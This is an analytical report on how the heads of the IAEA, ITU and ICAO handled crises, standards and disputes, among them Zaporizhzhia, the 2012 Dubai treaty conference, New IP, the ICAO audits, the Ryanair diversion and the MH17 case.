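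Findlay thinks governments wasted the chance that the Fukushima disaster gave them. Yet they took only a month longer to respond than they had after Chernobyl in 1986, and the bigger difference is in what the two heads of the International Atomic Energy Agency asked for. Blix wanted warnings after an accident and did not seek inspections, which he thought unattainable even soon after Chernobyl. Amano wanted something close to those inspections.

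### Zaporizhzhia since 2022

Russian troops took the Zaporizhzhia plant, Europe's largest, on 4 March 2022 and left its Ukrainian staff to run it. That week IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi set out seven conditions for nuclear safety in war: intact buildings, working safety equipment, staff free from undue pressure, outside electricity, supplies, radiation monitoring and contact with the regulator. He visited another Ukrainian plant before the end of the month, but did not reach Zaporizhzhia until 181 days after its capture.

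Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, needed the consent of both Ukraine and Russia to visit the occupied Zaporizhzhia plant in 2022. In June Ukraine's nuclear company said it had not invited him and that a visit would legitimize the occupation. Russia wanted the agency's team to come through territory it held. Shelling around the plant in August made both governments more willing, and President Putin dropped his demand about the route after a call with the French president, Emmanuel Macron. On 1 September Grossi and his team crossed the front line from the Ukrainian side, after fighting had held them up for hours. Some of the experts stayed, and the agency has had staff at the plant ever since.

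Five days after reaching the Zaporizhzhia plant in September 2022, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi reported that Russian military vehicles were in the turbine halls and called for a protection zone around the plant. He did not say who was shelling it. Russia's ambassador to the UN regretted that Grossi had not blamed Ukraine, and President Zelensky wanted an explicit demand that Russia withdraw its forces from the site. Moscow renewed its complaint after drones hit the plant in April 2024. Grossi now needs Russia's consent to become UN Secretary-General, but he was already declining to assign blame in 2022.

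Governments never agreed on the zone. The Board voted 26 to 2 to call on Russia to leave the plant, but Russia ignored the call. In May 2023 Grossi instead offered the Security Council five principles. They rule out attacks from or against the plant, its use as a base for heavy weapons or for troops who could attack from it, threats to its outside power supply, attacks on or sabotage of its essential systems, and anything that undermines the other four. The principles are not binding, and Ukraine objected that they did not require Russia to leave.

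The agency's staff also depend on both armies to get in and out. Replacement teams normally crossed the front line, and fighting often delayed them. In December 2024 a drone wrecked one of the agency's cars on the way. In March 2025 a team travelled through Russian-held territory for the first time, as Moscow had wanted from the start. Ukraine's foreign ministry accused Russia of obstructing the usual route to force the change.

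The IAEA's presence at the Zaporizhzhia plant has not prevented losses of outside power. The reactors have produced no power for at least four years, but their fuel still needs cooling. Ten lines connected the plant to the grid before the war, and now there is one. The plant had lost all outside power ten times by September 2025. The 28th loss came on 25 November 2026, reportedly because of military activity (World Nuclear News, *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs*, 2026). The staff ran two diesel generators, turned off the heating in freezing weather and ran some pumps only intermittently to save fuel. The IAEA estimated that the diesel would last "more than ten days".

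Grossi's International Atomic Energy Agency arranged a local ceasefire, the ninth since October 2025, so that engineers could repair the power line to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which they did on 5 December (World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia's external power supply restored* (2026)). Russia and Ukraine still accuse each other of endangering the plant (Reuters' *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026)). Both have nevertheless agreed to all nine ceasefires, which they might have refused if the other side had asked.

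### Initiative or invitation

| | Chernobyl | Fukushima | Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days until the head's visit | About 9, to Moscow | 6, to Tokyo | 181, to the plant |
| Whose consent he needed | Soviet Union | Japan | Ukraine and Russia |
| Access | A flight past the reactor | Monitoring teams after a week, a full mission after ten weeks | Permanent staff, with limits on where they can go |
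| What the agency published early on | Mostly Soviet assurances | Mostly Japanese data | Its own staff's observations |
| Rules that followed | Two binding conventions | A voluntary action plan | Principles that bind nobody |

Whether an IAEA head gains access to a site depends more on what the affected state wants than on how hard he pushes. Amano, whom critics called slow, travelled soonest, but Japan opened up to him only when it needed an outside endorsement. Grossi spent months asking to enter Zaporizhzhia and got in once both Russia and Ukraine saw some use in his presence. He has been just as persistent over Iran's bombed enrichment sites but has not gained access.

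Each man's initiative is clearer in what he did once he had access. No treaty required Grossi to leave staff at Zaporizhzhia, and a more cautious head might have withdrawn the whole team and then written a report. Blix put his treaty proposals before the Board within weeks, while governments were still alarmed. The strongest criticism of Amano is that he did not publish analysis in March 2011 that he could have released without any government's permission.

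## Telecommunications standards and radio interference at the ITU

The ITU's Secretary-General has no technical findings to publish, unlike the director general of the IAEA, who can publish findings that a government dislikes. Governments and companies write the ITU's standards, governments alone write its radio rules, and twelve elected specialists handle the worst disputes over interference. The Secretaries-General since 2007 have been Hamadoun Touré of Mali, Houlin Zhao of China and Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the United States.

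### From contribution to standard

An ITU standard begins with a contribution, a paper in which a member proposes new work or a change to an existing text. Contributions can come from states or from the ITU's other members, which include more than a thousand companies, universities and research institutes. The paper goes to a study group, a committee of members' experts that covers one field, such as cybersecurity. If the group takes up the idea, a small team drafts a text and revises it over several meetings, usually until no one still objects.

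Approval follows one of two routes. For a purely technical text, the director of the standardization bureau publishes the draft for four weeks of comment, and it becomes a standard if no member raises a substantial objection. For a text that touches on regulation or policy, the director asks all member governments whether the study group may consider approval, and at least 70 per cent of those that reply must agree. The group then meets, and opposition from a single government can stop the text.

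The ITU calls its standards Recommendations, and they are not binding unless a country writes them into law. Manufacturers adopt many of them anyway because they want their equipment to work with other companies' products. H.264, a video compression standard the ITU developed with two other standards bodies, is on almost every phone. Every four years, members hold an assembly that decides which study groups should exist and appoints their chairs. The 2024 assembly in New Delhi created a study group for multimedia and cable technologies, according to the ITU's *Report on the Implementation of the Strategic Plan* (2026).

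### Radio rules and harmful interference

The Radio Regulations are a treaty that binds every member. They divide the radio spectrum into bands and allocate each band to one or more uses, such as mobile phones, broadcasting or satellite navigation. Governments revise them every three or four years at a World Radiocommunication Conference. Between conferences, study groups work out whether a proposed new use would interfere with existing ones. The 2023 conference in Dubai covered more than thirty agenda items, and the next will be held in Shanghai in 2027.

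When a government licenses a transmitter that could cause interference in other countries, it notifies the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau. The bureau checks the notice against the Radio Regulations and enters the station in an international register. Registration gives the station a claim to protection from interference by later users of the same frequency.

If a station receives harmful interference, its government first writes to the government responsible for the transmitter, and the two are supposed to solve the problem together. Either can ask the bureau for help, for instance in finding the source. If the interference continues, the bureau's director can bring the case to the Radio Regulations Board, which meets a few times a year. The Board can conclude that a government is breaking the rules and urge it to stop, but it cannot fine anyone or switch off a transmitter. The ITU's Constitution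 also leaves governments "entire freedom" over military radio, although they should avoid interference as far as possible.

The Secretary-General has little formal part in any of this.

| Step | Who decides | The Secretary-General can | The Secretary-General cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting work on a standard | Study group members | Promote a subject in speeches and at events | Submit the proposal or reject one |
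| Approving a standard | Members, or governments alone on policy matters | Pay for meetings and staff within the budget | Approve, amend or delay the text |
| Changing the Radio Regulations | Governments at a radio conference | Help organize the conference and advise it | Vote |
| Resolving interference | The governments concerned, then the Board | Appeal publicly for restraint | Decide a case or overrule the Board |
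| Changing the ITU's mandate | Governments at the Plenipotentiary Conference | Report on past work and prepare draft plans | Vote on the mandate or veto a change |

### Touré and the Dubai conference of 2012

Touré's hardest test was the revision of the International Telecommunication Regulations, a separate 1988 treaty that dealt mainly with telephone traffic between countries and how national phone companies paid each other for it. In 2006, at the conference that first elected Touré, governments decided to revise the treaty at a meeting in 2012. By then, most international traffic ran over the internet, which the treaty barely covered.

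Many Western governments and internet companies feared that the revision would give states control over the internet. Touré tried to reassure them by saying that the conference was not about governing the internet and that the ITU would follow its tradition of working by consensus, without votes. He could not guarantee either, since governments choose what to propose and the conference's rules allow them to call for a vote. Partway through the conference, a draft from Russia and several Arab states became public. It would have given governments equal rights to manage the internet's names and addresses. Its sponsors withdrew it, but it confirmed the fears of the Western governments and companies.

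In the early hours of 13 December, the conference chair, Mohamed Nasser al-Ghanim of the United Arab Emirates, asked delegates to raise their nameplates so he could gauge support for a non-binding resolution inviting the ITU to play a part in the internet's growth. He saw more support than opposition and treated the resolution as adopted. When Spain asked whether that had been a vote, he said it had not. Later that day Iran forced a formal vote on a sentence in the treaty's preamble about states' right of access to international telecommunication services, which passed by 77 votes to 33, with 8 abstentions. The American delegation then announced that it would not sign the treaty, and others followed. The next day 89 states signed it and 55 did not. The 55 included the United States, Japan, Australia and every member of the European Union.

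The vote probably did more to set the timing of the walkout than to cause it. The United States also objected to new articles on spam and network security, and to the internet resolution. During the conference the House of Representatives had voted 397 to 0 for keeping the internet free from government control. The split would most likely have happened without Touré's assurances, since any Secretary-General would have faced the same two camps with the same lack of power. But the assurances may have made matters worse, because delegates who had relied on them saw an internet resolution and a vote go through within a day. If he had promised only to try for consensus, he would have been less open to criticism.

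The practical damage was limited, because phone companies by then settled most of their payments through private contracts. The revised treaty came into force in 2015 between the states that accepted it, while the 1988 text still governs relations with the others. The quarrel over the internet eased because the United States gave up its contract with ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates internet names and addresses, in 2016. The ITU's head had nothing to do with this. Alexander, who managed the transition for the American government, argues that it undercut the charge that Washington controlled the internet. She had a stake in the policy's success, but Russia and China did lose their best argument.

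### Zhao, Huawei and the Belt and Road

Zhao had worked at the ITU since 1986, and had headed its standardization bureau and served as Touré's deputy before succeeding him in January 2015. His critics point first to his comments on Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment. In April 2019, while the United States was pressing its allies to keep Huawei out of their new mobile networks, Zhao told reporters in Geneva that nobody had yet produced proof against the company. He said blacklisting it was therefore unfair and it should have an equal chance to bid.

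The argument was respectable, and some Western governments partly shared it. In January 2020 Britain still planned to give Huawei a limited role. But the Secretary-General does not judge the security of equipment, and nothing in Zhao's duties required him to defend a company from his own country. He could not easily have shown that he would have said the same about a firm from elsewhere. His words had little visible effect. Britain reversed its decision that July, after new American sanctions cast doubt on Huawei's supply of chips.

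Zhao also praised the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, and offered the ITU's cooperation with its telecommunications projects. This is weaker evidence of national loyalty, because officials whose organizations want more investment in poor countries had reason to welcome Chinese money whatever their nationality. António Guterres, who is Portuguese, spoke at China's Belt and Road forum in 2017 as UN Secretary-General. The programme also suited Chinese equipment makers, so Zhao's support could serve both the ITU's mission and his country's industry.

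### New IP

In September 2019 Huawei, the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Unicom, and China's industry ministry asked the ITU's standardization advisers to start planning "New IP", a replacement for the Internet Protocol. This proposal did the most to make Western governments suspicious of China's role at the ITU, though it came from outside the secretariat.

The Internet Protocol (IP) is the set of rules computers use to put data into packets, address them and pass them from network to network. It does not guarantee that a packet will arrive, or how quickly. Huawei's design would have let packets carry instructions about the delay or capacity they needed, and let addresses vary in length so that very different networks could connect. The company's engineers argued that remote surgery, factory robots and holographic calls would need guaranteed delivery and speed. They also wanted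 to build security checks into the network itself.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body of engineers that maintains the existing protocol, wrote to the ITU in March 2020 that it saw no evidence that these needs were beyond current technology. It warned that a second set of protocols would make it harder for networks to work together. The *Financial Times* reported that month that the design could let a network cut off traffic to or from a particular address, and that Western governments feared it would help authoritarian states control their citizens. Russia supported the proposal, while the United States, Britain and other European countries opposed it.

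The proposal was hard to pass because ITU study groups had to take up the work, and they look for consensus, so sustained opposition from a few large countries was enough to stall it. By the end of 2020 the groups had not agreed to go ahead. The assembly that might have revived the proposal, postponed to March 2022 because of the pandemic, did not adopt it. Approval would not have guaranteed success either, because ITU standards are voluntary and most of the companies that would have had to rebuild their networks saw no need to.

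New IP stalled under Houlin Zhao, a Chinese Secretary-General who had once run the standardization bureau. A different head would probably not have saved it, since it is hard to imagine one better placed to help. A hostile head could not have stopped it sooner, because the Secretary-General cannot reject a member's contribution. The bureau that served the study groups had its own elected director at the time, Chaesub Lee of South Korea. Zhao's nationality may have made Western governments more suspicious of the plan, but they had many other reasons to oppose it.

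Less visible posts may have mattered more than the Secretary-General's. In 2018 a study group set up a team, chaired by the Huawei engineer Richard Li, to consider what networks would need by 2030. The team's work supplied part of the case for New IP. Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI* quotes Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the ITU's cybersecurity study group, as saying of the Chinese that "they have planned it, they have organized themselves". He complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is. If he is right, governments that worry about Chinese influence should pay more attention to who attends and chairs technical meetings than to who is Secretary-General.

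Disputes over the internet also continued after Zhao left office. At the 2024 assembly, under Bogdan-Martin, delegates encouraged governments to consider buying equipment ready for IPv6, the newer version of the existing internet protocol. The DNS Research Federation reported that the outcome seemed uneventful but had required intense negotiation to keep objectionable language out of the resolutions.

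### Bogdan-Martin and AI

Bogdan-Martin has used her office to bring people together, which needs no vote. She has enlarged the AI for Good summit, the ITU's main event on AI, which began in 2017 under Zhao. In 2025, the summit and a parallel meeting on digital development drew about 11,000 visitors to Geneva. In July 2026 the two events attracted over 12,000 participants from 177 countries, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). She added days devoted to AI governance in 2024 and 2025. The ITU also launched a database of AI standards with ISO and IEC, the two other main international standards bodies, and signed a joint statement with them in Seoul in December 2025.

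None of this gives the ITU authority over AI developers. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), which she submitted to the Council, groups the work under solutions and knowledge, skills and capacity, and standards and policy. She asked the Council only to "note" the report, and it did. The Council had more say over money, and according to ITU (2026) it divided more than 11 million Swiss francs of savings among many purposes, including short-term staff for AI for Good. The ITU's own attendance figures measure interest in its events and are weak evidence of whether AI has become safer.

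Her own government then tried to narrow this work. Resolution 214, the ITU's mandate on AI, dates from 2022 and grew out of proposals from the United States, Canada and European countries. CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026) reported that in September 2026 President Trump called international control of AI a "globalist scheme". Before the Doha conference, the United States proposed replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the resolution, deleting its references to shared concerns and barring the ITU from supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics. CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, an opinion piece by the consultant Anthony Rutkowski, compares this with five more modest proposals, one each from African states, European states, Arab states and Australia, and a joint one from China,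 India and Vietnam.

Bogdan-Martin's case is unusually good evidence on whether a head follows her home country. She had held AI governance days that the American proposal to the conference might have ruled out. The United States still nominated her for a second term, so it evidently valued having an American in the post more than agreement on AI. It also pursued its aim through a conference proposal, as any other government would have had to do.

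### Satellite jamming and Starlink in Iran

The Radio Regulations Board has ruled against powerful governments during Bogdan-Martin's time in office. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, jamming has disrupted satellite navigation for aircraft and ships around the Baltic Sea. Estonia, Lithuania and other Baltic governments complained to the Board in 2025. The Board urged Russia to end the interference, but the jamming continued. In 2024, the Board had considered complaints from several European countries about interference with their television and communications satellites, and had linked the interference to ground stations in Russia.

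Bogdan-Martin could not take part in these decisions. In March 2025 she and the heads of ICAO and the International Maritime Organization issued a joint statement expressing "grave concern" about interference with satellite navigation, without naming any country. A Secretary-General can do little more than make a public appeal like this. The Board was blunter, although governments also elect its members.

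Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, operated in Iran without the government's permission, and many Iranians used it to get around censorship and shutdowns. Under the Radio Regulations, a satellite operator needs a country's authorization to serve terminals there. Iran complained to the Radio Regulations Board, which found in 2023 and 2024 that the service broke the rules. The Board called on the United States and Norway, which had registered the satellites, to have the terminals in Iran disabled. It did not accept that this was impractical, since Starlink had cut off unauthorized terminals in other countries. The service kept running, and during Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025, SpaceX's owner, Elon Musk, announced that it was on.

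Human rights groups have reason to dislike the outcome, because the Board upheld a government's right to keep its citizens off an uncensored network. But the rule protects every state's control over its own airwaves, and the Board has no mandate to weigh censorship. The Board applied the law against the United States and in Iran's favor while an American headed the ITU, which suggests that separating the Board from the Secretary-General works as intended. Its weakness is enforcement, since Russia and the United States could both ignore it with few consequences.

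### What Doha decided

Governments met again in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. According to ITU's *Documents*, member states and the State of Palestine could submit proposals, while observers could submit information papers through the Secretary-General. Gibson (2026) reported in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* that the 179 participating states reached consensus on priorities for AI, network resilience, connectivity and space communications. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* adds that 158 of them signed the conference's Final Acts, a much better result than in Dubai fourteen years earlier.

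The agreed priorities on AI include standards for security and for interoperability, so that systems from different makers can work together. These fit the narrower role that the United States wanted, but they do not show that the ban on governance work passed. The ITU still used the term AI when it announced the result. During the conference, on 16 November, it had also promoted a pledge on AI's climate footprint with the presidency of the COP31 climate summit, according to ITU's *Press Releases, Media Advisories and Statements*.

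The dispute from Dubai also returned. Some governments wanted to renegotiate the 2012 treaty, and others wanted to end the long series of reviews that followed it. African states submitted an amendment on the review process two days before the conference opened, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. The Internet Society, a non-profit group that supports an open internet, opposed new negotiations and pointed to the divisions of 2012. In its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026), the society urged its local chapters to lobby their national delegations, which had the votes. The ITU's closing announcement did not explain how governments had settled these proposals, and the ITU restricted the provisional text to authorized users.

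The conference widened the ITU's work in one clear way, by adopting its first resolution on radio communications for missions to the Moon. Bogdan-Martin welcomed it in a statement from ITU (2026). China, Russia and Brazil submitted the text together, according to Global Times' *ITU adopts first-ever resolution on spectrum use for lunar exploration* (2026), a report in Chinese state media. Russia was thus able to help write the ITU's agenda despite failing to win an elected post in Doha.

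## Aviation rules, audits and findings at ICAO

At one meeting in July 2022, the ICAO Council amended the operating rules for airliners by 35 votes to none, according to ICAO. It then considered the case of a Ryanair flight that Belarus had diverted to Minsk, and Russia objected to the conclusion most other members reached. The same governments handled both under the same President. At ICAO, unlike the ITU, one political body writes the technical rules and judges states accused of breaking the treaty.

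### Standards and differences

The Chicago Convention has 19 technical annexes, on subjects from pilots' licences to accident investigation. They contain most of ICAO's more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, and a proposal typically takes about two years to become one, according to ICAO.

An expert group drafts the text and passes it to the Air Navigation Commission, whose members are nominated by governments but serve as independent experts. The commission sends the draft to governments and industry for comment, revises it and forwards a final version to the Council with an assessment of its effects, as Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard* explains. Two-thirds of the Council must vote to adopt the standard, which then takes effect unless a majority of all member states register their disapproval. In urgent cases the Council can skip the consultation, as it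 did for the 2022 amendment.

Under Article 38 of the Convention, a state that can't or won't follow a standard must notify ICAO at once of how its own practice differs, or within sixty days if the difference results from a change to an existing standard. Officials call this filing a difference. The state doesn't need permission, and ICAO doesn't penalize it but does inform the other members. The duty covers standards but not recommended practices.

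A state that files a difference from an ICAO standard can still have its aircraft turned away, because other states must recognize its licences and airworthiness certificates only if its requirements meet ICAO's minimum. Over the high seas, no state may depart from ICAO's rules of the air.

The system depends on governments reporting honestly. A government that reports no differences from ICAO standards may be following all of them, or may not know which ones it is breaking. Nobody systematically checked compliance during ICAO's first fifty years.

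### Safety audits

At the 1992 Assembly, members raised concerns that some governments could not supervise their airlines. The United States began its own assessments of foreign regulators that year and later published the results. Airlines from a country that failed could not add flights to the United States. ICAO started a voluntary programme, and in 1998 the Assembly made audits regular and compulsory for all members. According to ICAO, these audits began in January 1999.

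The auditors examine the government, not individual airlines. They look at its aviation law, whether it has enough trained inspectors and what it does when they find a fault. At first the audits covered only staff licensing, aircraft operation and airworthiness. In 2005 ICAO extended them to all the annexes that deal with safety, and carried out about 40 a year until 2010.

Publication came more slowly. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2007), a non-profit research group, each government received a confidential report, which outsiders could read only if the government released it, as Australia did. In March 2006 the heads of national aviation authorities met in Montreal and agreed to make results public within two years, and by mid-2008 every member had consented. The trade magazine FlightGlobal had written as the rules tightened that a "benign system" had suddenly "been given teeth",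 but the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) noted that a government could post as little as a one-page chart.

Other governments apply most of the pressure on countries with poor audit results. If auditors find a serious risk that a regulator is not dealing with, ICAO issues a "significant safety concern". It issued one over Thailand in 2015. Japan and South Korea had already stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States downgraded the country's safety rating that December. Thailand set up a new regulator and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO withdrew the warning in October 2017. The pressure worked because Thailand had a large tourist industry to protect and money to spend on inspectors. A poor country with a single small airline has less of both, and needs more than publicity to train its staff.

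ICAO (2025) reports that by January 2025 it had audited 187 of its 193 members, which oversee 99 per cent of international air traffic. The audits have also covered powerful states. In 2022 ICAO issued a significant safety concern about Russia, which had put hundreds of leased foreign aircraft on its own register without their owners' consent.

### Kotaite's thirty years

Assad Kotaite, a Lebanese lawyer, was ICAO's Secretary General from 1970 to 1976 and President of the Council from 1976 to 2006. FreightWaves' *Former ICAO council president dead at 89* reported that he won eleven terms, whereas today's rules allow two. Since the President has no vote, his influence came from persuasion and wide contacts. His predecessor, Walter Binaghi, had argued that a permanent Council needs an independent official who can mediate between its members. Critics doubt that the work justifies having both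 a President and a Secretary General.

Kotaite presided over every step from voluntary audits to the agreement on publication. He also defended the audits in public and, after the attacks of September 2001, promoted a similar programme for airport and airline security. In a 2002 speech published by the Center for Strategic Decision Research, he said nearly all members had been through a safety audit, "with encouraging results". But the American assessments had already hurt airlines from countries with weak regulators, which gave governments a reason to prefer a common system run by ICAO. ICAO would probably have had audits without Kotaite, though he probably made the system easier for developing countries to accept, because he was an official from one of them and they had known him for decades.

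Assad Kotaite's work on disputes is harder to judge because much of it was private. He helped recover Kuwaiti airliners that Iraq had seized in 1990 and mediated between the United States and Cuba. While he was President, North and South Korea agreed to link their air traffic control, which opened airspace under North Korean control to foreign airlines in 1998. His memoirs are a main source for these negotiations. Uniting Aviation's *ICAO Spotlight on Dr. Assad Kotaite*, a tribute from ICAO's own magazine, relies on the memoirs.

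The evidence is better for two airliners that military forces shot down during his presidency. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter destroyed Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, and killed all 269 people on board. Two weeks later the Council voted 26 to 2, with 3 abstentions, to have the Secretary General investigate. In March 1984 it voted 20 to 2, with 9 abstentions, to condemn the Soviet use of force. Some governments evidently supported an investigation but not a condemnation, though the Council's membership had also changed between the two votes.

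In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. The Council deplored the loss and attributed it to errors in identifying the aircraft, but did not condemn the United States. Unlike the Soviet forces in the earlier case, the American crew was fighting Iranian boats at the time and believed a warplane was attacking. The United States also had more allies on the Council than the Soviet Union did. Kotaite presided over both decisions, so his views can't explain the difference.

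The lasting result of the Korean disaster was Article 3 *bis* of the Convention, which an extraordinary Assembly unanimously adopted in May 1984. It requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Governments agreed on the text in eight months but took another fourteen years to ratify it. As with the treaties that followed Chernobyl, they acted quickly while they were still alarmed, and they did not assign blame in the text.

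### Kotaite's successors

Roberto Kobeh González of Mexico succeeded Kotaite in 2006 and oversaw the publication of audit results, which governments had already promised. Olumuyiwa Benard Aliu of Nigeria, President from 2014 to 2019, faced the kind of dispute Kotaite had specialized in when Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to Qatar's aircraft in June 2017. ICAO helped arrange emergency routes over the Gulf, and Qatar brought a case to the Council.

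The four states argued that the Council had no jurisdiction. The Council rejected their objections by 23 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions, according to the *Summary of the Judgment of 14 July 2020* (2020) of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court. The ICJ upheld the decision. But the blockade ended in January 2021 through a political settlement among the Gulf states, before the Council had ruled on whether it was legal.

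Salvatore Sciacchitano of Italy, President from 2020 to 2025, presided over more findings against states than any of his predecessors, including those on the Ryanair diversion and Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. The Council's members did the voting, the accused states were Belarus and Russia, and most of the cases were decided after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the number of findings should not be attributed to boldness on his part. Kotaite's successors have each served less than ten years, so they have also had less time to build the personal trust that private mediation requires.

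### The 2016 breach under Fang Liu

The Secretary General is less involved in such disputes but manages the staff. That part of the job brought Fang Liu of China, who held the post from 2015 to 2021, her most serious controversy. In November 2016 hackers took control of two ICAO servers. AFP's *UN aviation agency ICAO was ‘hacked by Chinese group’* reported that Lockheed Martin, the American aircraft maker, alerted ICAO. The hackers gained access to the passwords of more than 2,000 users and could read, send or delete their emails. Within half an hour they had also infected the website of at least one member government, Turkey, according to The Peninsula.

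The public learned of this more than two years later. Documents obtained by CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, suggested that members of ICAO's computer team had tried to hide how badly they had handled the attack (Arbec, 2019, *Montreal-based UN aviation agency tried to cover up 2016 cyberattack, documents show*). Confidential sources told CBC that Liu had shelved internal recommendations to investigate four members of the team and their superior, James Wan, according to a copy of the report in Milenio Stadium. All five still worked at ICAO at the time.

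ICAO replied that the report contained many errors and that its author had "greatly exaggerated" how serious the malware was. It added that it had no operational role in aviation, so a breach of its data could not endanger flights (AFP). That is a fair point about safety, but it does not answer the charge that managers protected their staff from an inquiry.

The hackers probably belonged to a group linked to the Chinese state, and the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Chinese state-affiliated hackers infiltrate UN civil aviation body’s servers* pointed out that Liu was a former Chinese official. No published evidence shows that she acted for Beijing, though the suspicion is understandable. An ordinary wish to avoid embarrassment would also explain her conduct. An outside investigation in 2017 found that ICAO's antivirus software had detected the malware a year before the attack and nobody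 had cleaned the computers, which points to carelessness.

A senior official who had pressed for an inquiry later complained of retaliation. In 2019 the United States withheld dues and urged ICAO to protect whistleblowers better. ICAO then revised its ethics rules and began using the UN's internal oversight office to investigate staff, which made it harder for a Secretary General to set a complaint aside. ICAO's computer systems remained vulnerable, and in January 2025 it confirmed that an intruder had taken about 42,000 records from its recruitment database.

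### The diverted Ryanair flight

On 23 May 2021 Belarusian air traffic control told the crew of Ryanair flight FR4978 from Athens to Vilnius that there was a bomb on board, and directed the plane to Minsk. Police there arrested Roman Protasevich, an opposition journalist, and his companion. Four days later the Council, "by a majority decision", expressed strong concern and ordered an inquiry (ICAO).

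The first report, in January 2022, left gaps because Belarus had withheld information. The Minsk controller who had handled the flight then gave investigators an interview and audio recordings. In July the Council found that the bomb threat was deliberately false and condemned Belarus for unlawful interference with the aircraft (ICAO, 2022). Belarus's Foreign Ministry complained in *On the Report of the ICAO Working Group* (2022) that the investigators had still not questioned the pilots about why they landed in Minsk. That omission mattered less because the controller had described what officials told him to do.

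That autumn the Assembly endorsed the finding, with the support of a large majority of the delegations that spoke. Sciacchitano briefed the UN Security Council on the case, but neither step imposed a penalty.

ICAO's inquiry into the Korean airliner had met the same obstacle. The Soviet Union had secretly recovered the flight recorders, and ICAO could complete its account only in 1993, after Russia handed them over. ICAO's investigators have no right of entry, so they depend on the accused state, a defector or a change of government for evidence.

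### Malaysia Airlines flight MH17

A Russian-made missile destroyed flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014 and killed 298 people. In 2015 Russia vetoed a Security Council proposal for an international tribunal, but it has no veto at ICAO. In March 2022 Australia and the Netherlands, the home countries of most of the victims, took the case to the ICAO Council. Russia disputed the Council's jurisdiction, lost, and withdrew from the proceedings in June 2024, according to Meduza's *U.N. aviation authority rules Russia responsible for 2014 downing* (2025).

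On 12 May 2025 the Council found that Russia had violated Article 3 *bis*. ICAO announced that this was the first time the Council had decided the merits of a dispute between members, but did not give the vote count. The UK Government's *MH17* refers to "a clear majority". The table lists the votes on accused states for which results are public, and includes the 2022 amendment for comparison.

| Date | Council decision | For | Against | Abstaining |
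|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1983 | Investigate the loss of flight 007 | 26 | 2 | 3 |
| March 1984 | Condemn the Soviet use of force | 20 | 2 | 9 |
| June 2018 | Hear Qatar's case under the Chicago Convention | 23 | 4 | 6 |
| June 2018 | Hear Qatar's case under the agreement on air transit | 18 | 2 | 5 |
| July 2022 | Amend the operating rules for airliners | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| May 2025 | Find Russia in breach over MH17 | Clear majority | | |

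Russia appealed to the ICJ on 18 September 2025, arguing that the Convention does not apply in armed conflict because Article 89 preserves states' "freedom of action" in war. The Council had held that military operations conducted in accordance with the laws of war do not violate Article 3 *bis*, a narrower exception than the one Russia claims. Pezzano (2026), in *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*, contends that a state that starts an illegal war can't use that war to escape the treaty. He concedes that this argument would be hard to apply here, since there was no authoritative ruling that Russia was the aggressor in eastern Ukraine in 2014.

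Russia also objects that the Council relied on investigations led by the Netherlands, a party to the case. This is its more serious procedural complaint, though Russia weakened it by walking out before the final phase. The Council did give reasons for its decision, unlike in its earlier rulings. The ICJ had told it in 2020 that reasons would help on appeal. Foysal (2025), in *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction*, expects the court to re-examine both facts and law for the first time.

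Under the Convention, an appeal of this kind suspends the Council's decision until the court rules. Australia and the Netherlands had asked the Council to order Russia to negotiate over reparation, and the appeal allows Russia to put off those negotiations for years.

### Russia's lost seat

The Assembly elects the Council in three groups: states of chief importance in air transport, states that contribute most to air navigation facilities, and states that ensure every region is represented. No country has a permanent seat. European governments take turns as candidates, so that each one represents several countries, and all eight of their candidates won in 2022, according to ECAC's *Snapshot of the 41st ICAO Assembly* (2022).

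Russia stood in the first group that year and received 80 votes in a secret ballot, six short of the 86 it needed, FlightGlobal reported. The other ten candidates won easily. According to ch-aviation's *Russia loses ICAO governing council re-election bid*, this was the first time members had voted a country off the Council. In 2025 Russia again fell six votes short, receiving 87 of the 93 it needed, according to The Herald's *Russia fails to win back UN aviation council seat in rebuke* (2025).

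Russia had a third chance at a seat when the Council grew from 36 members to 40, but it did not stand. Ukraine's foreign ministry attributed this to Russia's diplomatic isolation, according to УНН's *Россия после двух провалов даже не решилась баллотироваться в Совет ИКАО* (2026). On 20 November 2026 the Assembly filled the new seats with Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye (Thome (2026), in *Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye elected to ICAO Council*). A majority on the Council, which chooses ICAO's two heads, is now 21 votes instead of 19.

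Russia's defeats were narrower than they sound, since at least eighty governments voted for it each time in a secret ballot. The defeats still had a practical effect, because Russia now has no vote on standards or on the next President. At the IAEA, by contrast, the most advanced nuclear states sit on the Board by designation, and the general membership cannot vote them off.

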